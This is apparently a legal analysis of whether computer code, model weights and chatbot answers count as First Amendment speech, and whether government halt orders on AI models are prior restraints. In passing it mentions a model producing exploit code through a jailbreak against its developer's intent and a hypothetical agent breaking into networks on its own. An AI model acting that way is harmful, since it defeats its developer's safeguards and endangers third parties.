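In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), computer security professor Matthew Green and an engineer challenged the same copyright statute. Green wanted to publish a book on getting around security systems. The D.C. Circuit remarked that writing and sharing code is speech under the First Amendment and, citing *Junger* and *Corley*, that every other appeals court to address the question agreed. It still declined to block the statute.

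As Defense Distributed acknowledges, the government had conceded in *Green* that the First Amendment applied, so the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide the point. Later judges can treat the court's remark as a considered view, but they are not bound by it. The remark could still carry weight in a dispute over a halt order, because companies often sue federal agencies in Washington, as Legion LegalTech did over the June 2026 directive.

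### The Third Circuit asks for proof

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and it had already fought the State Department over them. Its products include the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law applies to instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part.

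The company sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The parties spent years disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. In 2023 a district judge in New Jersey dismissed it and invited the plaintiffs to add facts about their files, but they appealed instead.

On 12 February 2026 Krause and two colleagues upheld the dismissal. Krause agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code, but she held that coverage "cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional". Anyone claiming coverage must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. The Amendment does not apply if the code only performs a function and nobody uses it, or intends to use it, to express anything. She compared writing such code to building a car engine.

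She then rejected Martin's analogy in *Junger* between code and a musical score. A score has no purely functional use, she wrote, because playing it makes music, which is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also observed that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. That is true, but it does not refute *Junger*, because Martin would have treated a ransomware program's source code as speech and still let the government ban it for a good enough reason.

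Defense Distributed also argued that its files were information and that the Supreme Court treats information as speech. Krause read the precedents more narrowly. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court had struck down limits on selling data about doctors' prescriptions because the state was trying to suppress marketing it disliked. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the information was a recorded telephone call about a teachers' union's negotiations, and whoever passed it on wanted people to know what the callers had said. Krause thought code was more like an aeronautical chart, which courts have compared to a compass. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the best-known chart cases are product liability suits about who should pay when a chart is wrong, and they did not decide whether the government could forbid publishing one.

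Krause told courts to look at five things when they decide whether the First Amendment covers code:

- its technical nature, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
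- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not say how much weight each carries, or whether a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another.

Krause never applied these factors in full to the gun files, because she found that the plaintiffs' complaint contained too little about them. The plaintiffs listed various file formats without saying which ones the New Jersey law restricted. Some files were plain text about federal gun laws, and the New Jersey law does not restrict those files. The plaintiffs described the rest as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, but also said that some were ready to go into a 3D printer. They asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, which Krause dismissed as a bare conclusion. She left open whether the First Amendment covers design files for guns.

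The ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. It should not be a problem for the researchers in Case C, whose paper on a training method contains a few lines of source code. They wrote those lines for other researchers, and the surrounding text explains the idea behind them. A lab that wanted to publish a complete training program would have to prove more. The lab would be wise to collect statements from engineers who learn from reading such programs, as Bernstein did from cryptographers. Under *Junger*, the same lab could establish First Amendment coverage just by pointing out that the program is source code.

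### Whether function matters to coverage

Everyone in this dispute accepts that programmers can convey ideas in code and that the government may sometimes regulate what code does. They disagree about when a judge should take its function into account. Martin's argument in *Junger*, which Defense Distributed adopts, has four steps:

1. The First Amendment covers writing that people use to exchange ideas.
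2. Programmers exchange ideas by writing and reading code.
3. Writing of this kind remains speech even if a machine can also act on it.
4. The Amendment therefore covers code, and its function matters only when a judge decides how far the government may regulate it.

Krause reasons differently:

1. The First Amendment covers expression, and an act is not expression merely because someone could learn from it.
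2. Some code performs a task without communicating an idea to anyone.
3. A judge therefore cannot tell whether the Amendment applies just from the fact that something is code.
4. The person claiming coverage must show that the restricted use expresses ideas.

The two positions differ over who has to supply the evidence and whether the potential to express ideas is enough. They are still closer than they first appear, because Krause does not say that a useful function cancels out proven expression. Bernstein and Junger would probably have satisfied her, since Bernstein was presenting research and Junger was teaching.

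Krause took her main argument against relying on potential from the law professor Orin Kerr. In *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000), Kerr observed that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, and that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so. Nobody thinks the First Amendment covers either act, but it would cover almost everything people do if the capacity to teach were enough.

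Defense Distributed's petition answers the argument behind the example without mentioning Kerr. Threats frighten people and incitement can cause riots, but the Supreme Court still treats both as speech and asks when the government may punish them, as it did for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The company wants courts to treat code the same way, so that practical effects may justify a restriction without putting the speaker outside the First Amendment altogether. It notes that the Court has refused to exclude new media such as films, the internet and video games, and it cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court held that expression need not carry a narrow, articulable message.

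Neither comparison fits code very well. A bank robber has already done harm, but someone who publishes a program has only given others the means to act. Publishing is closer to handing out a plan for a robbery, which is ordinarily speech even if the government can sometimes punish it. Kerr's example better suits someone who runs a harmful program or sends a virus that will run on arrival.

But threats and incitement work because a person understands them, whereas a program can work on a machine even if nobody has read it. Nelson similarly stressed in 1999 that most people who receive encryption code never read it. The Second Circuit's distinction among three audiences handles this difficulty better than either comparison, because it separates what a person can learn by reading a file from what the file makes a computer do. It also allows a judge to recognize the speech in a program without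 giving its function the same protection.

Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers published source code almost automatically, and the government must then justify its restriction. Under Krause's approach, a company that publishes source code could lose before the government has given any reason at all. Defense Distributed lost this way, and the court never considered whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint, whether it was content-based, or whether the state could have prevented untraceable guns in a less restrictive way.

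### CTRLPew v. Chiu and the petition to the Supreme Court

A federal district judge in Florida soon adopted Krause's five factors, calling her approach "persuasive" in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* on 27 February 2026. The judge refused the company temporary relief under the First Amendment because its pleadings lacked the facts needed to apply the factors. The test could therefore hurt a company that needs relief quickly. A lab with 90 minutes to obey a halt order, as Anthropic reportedly had, might go to court before it had gathered evidence about who reads its code and why.

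On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision (No. 26-184). They want the Court to decide whether the New Jersey court should have returned the lawsuit to Texas, and whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only when the person claiming coverage offers further signs of expressiveness.

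The petitioners say that the Third and Sixth Circuits are openly split, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes cases. They are right that Krause expressly refused to follow *Junger*. They also present *Corley* and *Green* as part of a broad consensus against her. *Corley* only partly supports them, because Newman had evidence that programmers read the code at issue, and Krause complained that she had none.

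The missing evidence makes this an awkward case for settling the question. New Jersey can argue that the plaintiffs might have succeeded under Krause's own test if they had accepted the invitation to describe their files. The code in *Junger* was ordinary source code, whereas Krause doubted that gun design files fit neatly into the categories of source and object code. The petitioners reply that no extra technical detail would remove the conflict over the legal rule. But in March one of them, the Second Amendment Foundation, had attributed the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities and perceived factual deficiencies" in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026).

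New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court asked for a response on 24 September, which took the case off the justices' agenda for 9 October. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, notes that a single justice can prompt such a request and that the request does not guarantee the Court will take the case. New Jersey got an extension and filed its brief opposing review on 25 November, the latest entry on the docket. If the justices refuse the case, the Third and Sixth Circuits will keep their different rules, and the refusal will not mean the Court agrees with Krause.

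## Whether a model's weights and its answers count as speech

In each of the code cases, a person had written the program in dispute. Nobody writes a model's weights, and nobody at the company writes the model's answers to users. A court would have to consider the weights and the answers separately. In Case A, where a lab plans an open-weight release, the agency stops the lab from distributing the weights, which are a file of numbers. In Case B, where a lab sells hosted access, the weights would stay on the lab's servers with or without an order, but the order deprives customers of the text the model would have generated.

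### The argument that weights are not speech

In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla told the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights might raise First Amendment problems. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that they would not, except in unusual cases. His argument, most of which Mark and Scher share, has five steps:

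1. The First Amendment covers code that people use to communicate with each other. It does not cover everything a person could learn from.
2. No person writes weights, because an algorithm sets them during training.
3. No person can read them either.
4. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something, namely apply the model to an input.
5. Publishing weights is therefore conduct, like distributing a machine part, and the First Amendment does not normally cover it.

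Rozenshtein supports the opening step with another of Orin Kerr's examples. The best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. The point about authorship comes from a later article Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. To show that weights are unreadable, Rozenshtein prints a toy model's source code next to its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can get nothing from the list of numbers. Mark and Scher add that cryptographers discussed Snuffle, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one.

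Both articles compare weights to object code and overstate how far the courts have gone in denying it protection. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein* decided that object code was not expressive, but the panel gave no opinion on that question. Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, which overlooks the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley*.

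They could make a better argument from the difference between object code and weights. Object code starts as text that a person wrote, but weights do not. People write the training program, but it specifies how the model should learn, not what the weights will be.

### The argument that weights are speech

Paradis disputes nearly every step. He first argues that weights are data, not instructions, because separate algorithms use them to do the calculations. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, by contrast calls weights "code" because they supply the rules that determine a model's outputs. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. A judge who followed the Third Circuit would care more about how people use the file, and people run the algorithms and the weights together.

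Paradis is more persuasive about human choice. Engineers decide which texts go into training and how much each should count. He compares them to the editor of an anthology, whose selection and arrangement copyright law protects even if someone else wrote every piece. If a developer trained one model only on Fox News transcripts and another only on MSNBC transcripts, the models would give very different answers. He also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a Supreme Court majority said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive.

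But readers of an anthology or a social media feed see the pieces the editor chose, while someone who downloads weights receives none of the training texts except passages the model has memorized. The maker of the Fox News model would still have a fair claim if it had built the model to express an outlook. An outlook is harder to find in a company's choice to train on as much good text as it can collect.

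Paradis answers the objection that weights are unreadable by pointing out that nobody can read the etchings on a CD or the raw data of a digital photograph, and that the First Amendment covers music even though music has no literal meaning. However, a CD player turns the etchings back into the recording the musicians made, while running a model does not recover any particular text, because the output depends on what the user asks. Paradis concedes that models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does, but he sees nothing in existing doctrine that makes this difference matter. His reading was reasonable in 2024, before the Third Circuit began to require proof of expressive use.

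### Weights as scientific evidence

Developers can also argue that researchers need weights to settle scientific disagreements. If a team claims that its training method removes a model's knowledge of how to write malware, other researchers cannot check this properly from the paper. They need to load the weights, examine the parts the team says it changed, and try to train the knowledge back in, which hosted access doesn't allow. An industry letter defending open-weight models (Microsoft, 2026) lists the freedom to "inspect" and modify a model as one of the benefits of such models.

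Rozenshtein partly accepts this argument. He admits that the raw output of a seismograph is just as unreadable as a file of weights, and that the First Amendment may protect scientific data. But he distinguishes weights from such data because people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. Judge Nelson made much the same argument in his *Bernstein* dissent. The Third Circuit instead considers the particular use that a regulation burdens, so a researcher could win there even if most downloaders only wanted a chatbot.

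The claim that nobody can read weights has become weaker since Rozenshtein wrote. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic identified millions of features, or patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, inside one of its Claude models. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated answers. In 2025 they traced some of the steps between a question and its answer, and found that a Claude model writing verse had chosen a rhyme before it began the line.

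Rozenshtein had partly allowed for this. He wrote that people cannot understand models without running them or using "sophisticated computational analysis", and the Anthropic researchers did both. The need for instruments shouldn't settle the matter, since astronomers can't read raw telescope data without them either. But the padlock example still applies. A geologist can learn a great deal from a rock, but that doesn't make the rock speech. Interpretability research shows that weights contain extractable information, but a developer must also show that someone is using the weights to communicate something to someone else. The research helps the developer's argument most when a team publishes weights so that others can see what it found inside.

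### Two releases under the Third Circuit's questions

Suppose a university team posts the weights that go with its malware paper so that others can test its claim. A company, meanwhile, posts the weights of a large general-purpose model with a short manual and a licence for commercial use. The Third Circuit listed five matters for a court to consider, and they would probably come out as follows:

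| What the court considers | University release | Company release |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers that no one can read unaided, which counts against coverage | The same |
| Use in context | Other researchers probe the weights and repeat the experiment | Most downloaders build products with them, though some do research |
| Who is communicating with whom | Researchers with other researchers | Mostly a company with its customers' computers |
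| Purpose | To prove a claim, although the model also runs | To perform tasks |
| What it communicates | Evidence for or against the paper | Hard to say, beyond the company's choices in training |

The university team could probably show that the First Amendment covers its weights, because it can name its audience and say what the weights are evidence of. The company would struggle if it said only that weights are information, much as Defense Distributed did with its gun files. It would do better with statements from outside researchers who study its models, since an order against publishing would also burden their work. The government would answer that these researchers are a small part of the audience. The Third Circuit did not say how many expressive users are enough.

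Rozenshtein also accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights mainly to make a point, for example as a protest against AI regulation. He thinks the government could still win by showing that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and is no greater than necessary.

Case A falls between the two releases because the lab has announced a general release and said nothing about research. In the Sixth Circuit, the lab could cite *Junger*, though that decision concerned only source code. In the Ninth Circuit, it could cite only the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion and decisions from outside the circuit.

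### The developer as speaker

Many people who deny that a model's weights are speech take a different view of its answers. *Securing the Weights*, a conference paper (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026), describes publishing weights as conduct but says this is consistent with scholarship that emphasizes listeners' rights in what a model writes. The debate over answers is mostly about whose speech they could be, because a model has no constitutional rights and some person or company with rights has to claim the answers as speech.

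*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) considers three claims: the developer's right to speak, the user's right to speak, and the user's right to listen. It compares the developer to a newspaper publisher who hires reporters and sets a direction without writing the articles. An AI company likewise chooses the training data and uses human feedback to change how the model answers. Some developers also give their models written principles about how to respond. But Volokh and colleagues admit that this argument may prove too much, because almost everything a company does affects what it says, including whom it hires and fires, and the First Amendment cannot protect all of it.

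Salib rejects the developer's claim. He argues that to communicate through software, a person must have something to say and must work to make the software say it. The creator of the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border guard for a totalitarian state, met both conditions. The makers of a general-purpose model, by contrast, want it to be able to say almost anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably had no message. Claude's answers might favor Paul McCartney while everyone who built it prefers George Harrison, and they would not consider that a fault. Salib adds that training a model in certain values does not change this, because a model with Buddhist values can still talk about the weather.

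AI companies' disclaimers support the argument that a model's answers are not its developer's speech. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) quotes Google's notice that suggestions from its Gemini model do not represent Google's views. A company that claimed every answer as its own speech would also find it harder to avoid liability for the defamatory ones.

Salib is probably right about most answers, but his argument is weaker for those a developer has deliberately shaped, such as a refusal to help with weapons or a standard way of handling questions about abortion. *Moody* is the closest Supreme Court authority on such choices. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because they had not considered the laws' full range of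 applications, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to include in a feed.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about automation. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that support a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she thought the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does nearly all the deleting. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what is hateful. No other justice joined her opinion, and she was discussing the removal of people's posts, not text that a model writes.

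On Barrett's reasoning, a developer has the best claim that an answer is its own speech when its staff decided the content in advance. That would have been a problem for Anthropic in June 2026, because the government objected to answers that Anthropic had tried to prevent. The company could hardly have described exploit code obtained through a jailbreak as its own message. It would have had to rely on all the other answers that became unavailable when the model did.

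### The user as speaker

People also use models to write things they intend to publish. Volokh and colleagues compare a model to a camera. Several appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public because recording makes later speech possible, even though the person filming has not yet said anything. Mark and Scher similarly describe a model's text as an amplified form of the user's own speech, and they doubt a court would care that the user could not predict the exact words. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein in the 1990s, applied this thinking to the June order, arguing that "Freedom of expression requires access to these tools."

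Salib replies that people question a model because they want something they had not thought of. When someone asks a friend a question, the friend's answer does not become the asker's speech. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish between generating text and using it. If a user publishes a paragraph that a model generated, the First Amendment covers the publication, but they think the user had no speech right to have the paragraph generated. They add that nobody has a right to the best available tool, since the government may restrict machine guns even if one might carve a more impressive sculpture than a chisel.

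The machine gun is a poor comparison for a halt order aimed at what a model writes, because the government restricts guns for reasons unrelated to sculpture. The filming cases, which protect a stage before publication, are also difficult for Atkinson and colleagues. They respond that someone typing a prompt, unlike someone filming, does not know what the result will be. The difference is real, but it shrinks as the user gives more detailed instructions. A novelist who dictates a plot and revises ten drafts has much more control over the result than a student who types in an essay question.

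Both papers leave users some First Amendment protection. Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on a model as a tool for producing speech. Atkinson and colleagues suggest something like a weak version of that test when a restriction predictably stifles people's later speech.

### The listener's right to receive an answer

Volokh and colleagues think the listener's claim is the strongest of the three, because it does not depend on the speaker having rights. They rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal statute required the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad that officials judged to be communist political propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American writer, challenged the law after officials held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Supreme Court struck it down without dissent. Justice Douglas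 relied on the rights of the addressee, who might be afraid to tell the government in writing that he wanted such material. In a concurrence, Justice Brennan said it was unclear whether the First Amendment protected a foreign government's propaganda, but that Americans had a right to receive it regardless.

Volokh and colleagues argue that a model's lack of First Amendment rights should not matter if the Chinese government's lack of them did not. They also note that Americans have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, even though courts say that dead people have no constitutional rights.

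Atkinson and colleagues answer that a right to receive speech requires speech to receive, and that speech requires someone who means something by it, as Aristotle and the editors of the *Peking Review* did. A city can remove a rock from a park, they add, even if someone finds deep meaning in its shape. Mark and Scher find the listener's argument perhaps the most compelling one for covering a model's answers, but they share the worry and say that hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a related theory from two Stanford law graduates, who argue that something is speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it.

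*Lamont* does not settle this, because people had written the mail. The answer depends on why listeners have rights. If their right exists only to complete the speaker's act of communication, Atkinson and colleagues are correct. If it exists so that citizens can gather information and make up their own minds, the source matters much less. An example from Volokh and colleagues favours this broader view. If a state forbade chatbots to criticize the government or discuss climate change, voters would lose arguments they might have found persuasive, and that loss would matter to them even though no human had composed the sentences.

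Some of Atkinson and colleagues' claims about the technology are out of date, including that models cannot make significant innovations, but their legal argument does not depend on them. They argue that protection requires conscious intention, and for the foreseeable future they would deny it to anything without a human author, however capable the machine. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have judges examine the human connection as a question of fact, asking how much of the training data people wrote and how far prompts shape the result. He thinks current chatbots pass this test, but a model trained mostly on other models' writing might not.

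Salib accepts that listeners have an interest in a model's answers, but he thinks a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason is enough to override it. Those phrases come from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused to let him into the country. The Supreme Court acknowledged the professors' right to hear him but would not look behind the official reason for keeping him out. The test strongly favors the government, but it comes from immigration law, where courts defer to the political branches far more than usual. An American who asks an American company's model a question is not asking the government to admit anyone, so *Lamont* seems closer.

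The listener's claim would have been harder to make against the June order, which on its face barred only foreign nationals. As Salib explains, the First Amendment protects everyone in the United States, citizen or not, but not foreigners abroad. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco could therefore have claimed a right to use Fable 5, but a customer in Toronto could not. American users lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, so they would have had to persuade a court that the government was responsible.

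### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first American judges to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did so in a wrongful death case. Sewell Setzer III, 14, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with Google and others. Character Technologies asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It relied mainly on its users' rights as listeners and, as Mintz (2025) reports, quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers.

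In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", and that the defendants had not explained why words a language model strings together should count as speech. She left open the possibility that they are speech, and according to a report by the Free Speech Center, she limited her conclusion to "this stage" of the case. She also ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' "speech". It is hard to see how users could have this right if the output is not speech, and Conway left that question for later.

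Her reasoning drew heavy criticism. The free speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that she had defined speech too narrowly and had wrongly relied on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes the ruling as "in the teeth of law and logic". The critics have a point about the concurrence, because Barrett asked whether anyone at a platform had made an expressive choice, which bears on the developer's claim but not on the listener's.

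No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the parties settled in January 2026. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, reports that other suits over harm from chatbots were continuing in August. *Garcia* binds no other judge. It also concerned a private claim for harm allegedly caused by a product, whereas a halt order would stop harmless answers along with those that might cause harm. In a challenge to such an order, the government would cite Conway's doubts that output is speech, and the developer would cite her decision to let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights.

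Branum objects on practical grounds to any rule that protects only human expression. Officials would need to tell human text from machine text, and no existing tool can do this reliably. They would probably end up making people prove their identity before posting online. This is a good reason to be wary of the rule in general, but it has little bearing on Case B, where everyone knows the text comes from the lab's model.

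### Who can sue

Branum argues that courts should ask whose rights a law burdens, rather than whether a machine can speak. Whose rights a halt order burdens also determines who can challenge it in court.

A developer can sue in its own name if a model's answers are the developer's speech, and users can sue for themselves if the speech rights are theirs, as speakers or listeners. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), a Virginia resident and two organizations challenged a ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban even though the plaintiffs were not the pharmacists who would have placed the advertisements. The Court later held in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that people cannot sue merely because they want to hear what someone else is saying online; they need a concrete and specific connection to the speaker. A business like Legion LegalTech,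 which had built its product on Anthropic's models, could show such a connection far more easily than an ordinary member of the public.

*Garcia* suggests that a developer can also assert its users' rights. This matters because the developer usually has more money than its users and better evidence about what the order stopped. But if the developer prefers to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, its customers will have to bring the claim themselves.

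In Case A nobody outside the lab has used the weights, so future downloaders would find it harder to show an injury. A researcher with a specific experiment planned would have a better chance than someone who was only curious. *Lamont* would be particularly useful if the government banned an open-weight model from China. The Chinese developer would probably have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who wanted the model could assert their own.

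### When an order about hosted access reaches speech

The government might argue in Case B that it is only switching off a machine. If weights are not speech, a court could see the servers that run them as ordinary equipment. But Rozenshtein, who thinks the object code of a video game is not speech, still accepts that the government could not ban the game's sale, because players have a right to what appears on the screen. He allows that restrictions on weights may violate users' rights in the same way if they prevent people from using a model. He did not think this would matter much to publication, since most people use models through the cloud, but an order against hosted access would cut off those people.

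The government's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials closed an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, even though the shop could no longer sell books there. Officials could rely on *Arcara* if they shut down a data centre for breaking fire regulations. They would have more trouble in Case B, where the agency is acting because of what the model might tell people about carrying out cyberattacks, which is much more like closing a bookshop because of its books.

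As well as answering people, models increasingly work as agents, which run programs and send commands to other computers with little supervision. If a model exploited a weakness to break into a network by itself, its commands would only operate machines, so under *Corley* they would fall outside the First Amendment even on a generous view of listeners' rights. If it explained the same weakness to a security engineer, who then had to decide what to do about it, the engineer would have a plausible claim to receive the explanation. An agency that disabled only a model's ability to act on other computers would therefore face a weaker First Amendment challenge than one that switched off the whole service.

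## Whether a halt order is a prior restraint

Even if a court accepts that the First Amendment covers a model's weights or the answers people get from it, the government can still defend a halt order. Defending it is much harder if the order is a prior restraint, because judges let officials punish some speech afterwards that they would almost never let officials stop in advance.

### What makes an order a prior restraint

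In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), which Mark and Scher quote, the Supreme Court defined prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" issued before the communications take place. Punishment after the speech has occurred falls outside the definition, even when it is severe. Ferris Alexander owned a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas in Minnesota. After a jury found seven of his magazines and videotapes obscene, the government confiscated his businesses and destroyed the stock, most of which no court had examined. The Court held that this was not a prior restraint, because Alexander remained free to open a new bookshop.

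The order in Case C, which forbids researchers to publish their paper, plainly fits the definition. The order in Case A also fits if posting weights is a communication. Case B is less obvious, because the agency switches off a running service and does not name any message it wants to stop.

### Near v. Minnesota

The presumption against prior restraints comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A 1925 Minnesota law let officials treat a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory newspaper" as a public nuisance and ask a judge to shut it down. In 1927 the county attorney in Minneapolis used the law against the *Saturday Press*, which had published nine issues accusing the police chief and other officials of protecting a gangster. The articles were also viciously antisemitic. A judge banned the existing issues and any future scandalous ones. The publishers could avoid the ban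 only by proving that their charges were true and published with good motives.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down, as applied to one newspaper, a state law that let courts shut down papers as nuisances. Chief Justice Hughes called such suppression "the essence of censorship". Officials who thought the paper's charges were false could sue for libel. Hughes also held that calling a newspaper a nuisance did not avoid the constitutional problem, because courts must test a statute by its operation and effect.

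Hughes allowed exceptions for obscenity, incitement to violence, and wartime publication of troop locations or the sailing dates of troop ships. The troop-ship example is narrow because anyone who reads the date can act on it at once, and the harm to a particular ship would be immediate. The government later tried to extend the troop-ship exception to the Pentagon Papers and to *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, with different results.

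### Injunctions, agency bans and licences

A prior restraint can be a court injunction, an agency ban or a licensing scheme. An injunction gives the speaker the most protection at the start, because a judge normally hears both sides before issuing a lasting one, but it is also the most dangerous to disobey. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King and other marchers who had defied an injunction without first asking the courts to lift it. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, the Court reversed a conviction under the city ordinance that the injunction was based on. In most courts, a lab must therefore obey an injunction while it appeals, even if the injunction is unconstitutional.

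An agency can issue a ban within hours and without a judge. A licensing scheme prohibits everyone it covers from speaking without approval, including people whom officials would have approved. But a speaker can usually ignore an unconstitutional licensing law and challenge it if prosecuted.

The June 2026 letter was formally a licence requirement but in effect an immediate ban on a single company. Anthropic could in theory have left its models running and raised the First Amendment as a defence to criminal charges, but few boards would take that risk.

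### What a licensing scheme must contain

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court set the basic rules for licensing speech. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors, which could reject it or order cuts. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film.

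Justice Brennan distrusted Maryland's film censorship board because a censor's job is to censor, so a censor may care less about free expression than a judge would. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. But in the only case whose length was on record, the first court ruling took four months and the appeal took another two. Few exhibitors would fight that long over one film, so in practice the censor's decision was often final.

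The Court did not forbid Maryland to review films in advance. It required three safeguards:

1. The censor must, within a brief period fixed in advance, either grant the licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
2. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.
3. The censor must start the court case and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.

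In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1968) rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days for the administrative stage and did not provide for a prompt ruling by a judge.

A deadline is little use if officials may refuse for any reason. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city required newspapers to get the mayor's permission before putting vending boxes on public pavements. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the ordinance did not limit those reasons, and he could add any terms he thought necessary. The Court struck this down, 4–3. It let the newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit, because a newspaper that needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften its coverage of him, and nobody could prove it.

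*Lakewood* allows such a challenge only if the law has a close enough connection to expression, or to conduct people commonly use for expression. The Court gave building permits as an example that lacks this connection. A vindictive official could deny one to a newspaper, but building permits are rarely an effective means of censorship.

### Bernstein's licensing ruling

Judge Fletcher applied both cases to encryption in *Bernstein*. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would harm national security or foreign policy, a standard she thought put no real limit on their discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and after a referral there was no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the agency, which only had to answer within a reasonable time, and no court could review the final decision. The scheme therefore failed all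 three of *Freedman*'s requirements.

Judge Nelson's dissent was based on the limit in *Lakewood*. Because he saw encryption code mainly as a tool, he thought the encryption rules were more like a building permit requirement than a permit requirement for newspaper boxes. A court would face the same disagreement over model weights. Rules on model releases expressly cover language models and apply to little else, which suggests a close connection to expression. But if most people download weights to run them, Nelson's argument is stronger than it was for source code.

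The withdrawal of the *Bernstein* opinion matters less for prior restraint than for whether code is speech, because lawyers can cite *Freedman* and *Lakewood* directly. Those decisions bind any court that accepts that the First Amendment covers the model.

### Looser rules for permits that ignore content

The Supreme Court does not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), organizers of rallies to legalize marijuana challenged a rule requiring a permit for any park event with more than fifty people. The district could refuse on thirteen listed grounds, such as a double booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event. It had to decide within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, and explain any refusal in writing.

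Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the permit scheme. Because the park district did not judge what speakers would say, the city did not have to file a lawsuit or prove its case each time it refused a permit. Content-neutral permit schemes still need standards clear enough to guide officials and allow effective court review.

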